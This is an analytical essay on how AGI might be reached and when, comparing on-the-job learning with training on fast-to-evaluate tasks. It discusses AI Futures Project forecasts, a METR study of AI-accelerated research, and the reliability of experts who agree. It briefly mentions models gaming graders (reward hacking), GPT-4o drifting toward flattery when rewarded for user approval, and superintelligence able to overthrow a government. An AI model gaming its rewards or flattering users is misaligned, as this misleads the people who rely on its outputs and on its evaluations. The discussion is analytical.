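In 2025, Patel proposed a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He expected AI to become more capable the way people mostly do, through experience in their field. Agents would do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would combine it. He credits this idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Patel expected it to take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as humans do. He didn't think the first company to make progress on this would dominate the market, because rivals would see how it worked and copy it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he also expects his company's model to learn from deployment.

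Brian Zhan, a partner at Striker Venture Partners, argues in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, that companies selling environments are really selling human feedback inside a simulator. He says that people have opinions rather than measurements, and that models can game whatever people build. He thinks the "durable signal comes from the world itself", and gives as examples Periodic Labs, which rewards models for materials that work in experiments, and Skild, whose robots learn from real-world feedback.

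Zhan is right that many graders depend on human judgement, and reward hacking is a serious problem. But a proof checker doesn't, and models have learned a lot of mathematics from verifiable rewards. Real results can also mislead, as OpenAI found when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval. Zhan chooses start-ups to invest in, and his talk was about which ones are worth backing, so he has a financial interest in where other people think the value lies. Mechanize has the opposite interest, because it sells environments, though neither interest makes an argument wrong. The talk's abstract gives examples of companies making this bet, but no results showing that it has worked.

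### What forecasts assume about slow feedback

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast leaves very little time to train AI on tasks that are slow to evaluate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

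METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of tests, and that the rate rose to about 29 after October 2025. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution between 1.1 and 2.5 times.

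METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but its evidence for this is redacted. Most tests in the index have clear goals and checkable results, so the study is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up progress on fast-to-evaluate tasks. It provides almost no evidence about how well AI learns from tasks that are slow to evaluate.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast from this acceleration when the superhuman researcher will arrive. One extends the recent improvement in models' judgement about which research to do, and gives mid to late 2027. Another extends the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third uses staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. These methods all measure AI's contribution to AI research, so slow feedback from other kinds of work matters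 only after the superhuman researcher exists.

If AI that outperforms experts at everything also arrives in 2027, that last step takes less than a year, so no agent built during it could have seen how its decisions turned out a year later. The forecast therefore implies that agents don't need such experience, or that old records and simulators can replace it. This follows from Kokotajlo's view that automated researchers will soon fix inefficient learning, but METR's study provides no support for it.

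In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a related weakness in their earlier methods. They explain that nobody knows what METR time horizon a model would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and have also tried using AI companies' revenue. Revenue helps because it reflects what customers find useful, including in work that no test covers.

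Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. This claim concerns what happens after developers build a capable system, so it is compatible with AGI arriving early and changing society slowly. But if agents have to learn at work, slow adoption would also delay AGI, because agents get no experience at companies that don't use them.

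Patel rejected slow adoption as an explanation for AI's limited economic effect in 2025. He argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that an AI with human abilities would fit in even more easily because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. He thought companies held back because the models weren't good enough. Both explanations could be true, because a company may reasonably refuse to reorganise its work around a model that can't yet learn how the company operates.

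### Speed, access and observation

Each route has its own scarce resource, which affects who could build AGI and where:

| Route to AGI | Scarcest resource | Could AGI come before wide deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fast tasks, then a few examples | Computing power and varied environments | Yes |
| An environment for every skill | People who can specify and check the work | Yes, if developers can copy enough of it |
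| Automated AI research | Computing power for experiments | Yes |
| Learning at work | Access to workplaces and laboratories | No |

More computing power and better algorithms could bring AGI within months if training on fast-to-evaluate tasks is enough, or if automated researchers can solve the remaining problems. But if agents have to learn from results that take a year to arrive, and need three rounds of trial and correction, AGI is at least three years away no matter how many chips a developer owns.

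Because Reed thinks agents need real practice, he concludes that organisations with detailed records of real work have far more bargaining power than they realise. He cites Ukraine as a country that already uses its data this way, and says that Europe, though behind in building frontier models, has a long history of science and industry to draw on. He also thinks AI companies might run businesses themselves, taking over one industry at a time, because they would then own the feedback. If fast tasks are enough, records of real work are still commercially useful, but withholding them wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI.

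The two answers also have different policy implications. Reed thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated research and to the models companies use internally. If he is wrong, those are the most important things to watch, because AGI could exist inside a company before anyone outside has used it.

Under gradual deployment, employers, customers and regulators would see agents make real mistakes for years before any agent became generally intelligent. If automated research produced general intelligence instead, they would have seen only weaker models, perhaps from several generations earlier. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. Long observation would provide better evidence, but not conclusive evidence, because an agent that keeps learning at work may behave differently a year later.

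### How much weight to give expert agreement

Forecasts of this kind have changed a lot in a short time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. By November, the AI Futures Project thought that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their errors, which show how uncertain the dates are.

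Other informed people gave different odds in the same month. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, according to Patel's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

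Even close agreement would be worth less than the number of experts suggests, because they rely on much of the same evidence. If n forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The AI Futures update has six authors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average of their forecasts is about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent forecasts. Mowshowitz complains that many people changed their forecasts after METR's report when they should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress. If so, part of the apparent agreement in November came from many people reacting to one report.

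Two people could also agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 but disagree about whether slow experience is necessary. One might expect automated researchers to make it unnecessary, while the other might expect agents to have had four years of it by then. Forecasts about particular kinds of work would be more useful, because we could use the results to tell who was right. If models can beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027, as Erdil expects, researchers could put the same models in unfamiliar jobs and measure whether they learn as quickly as new employees do.
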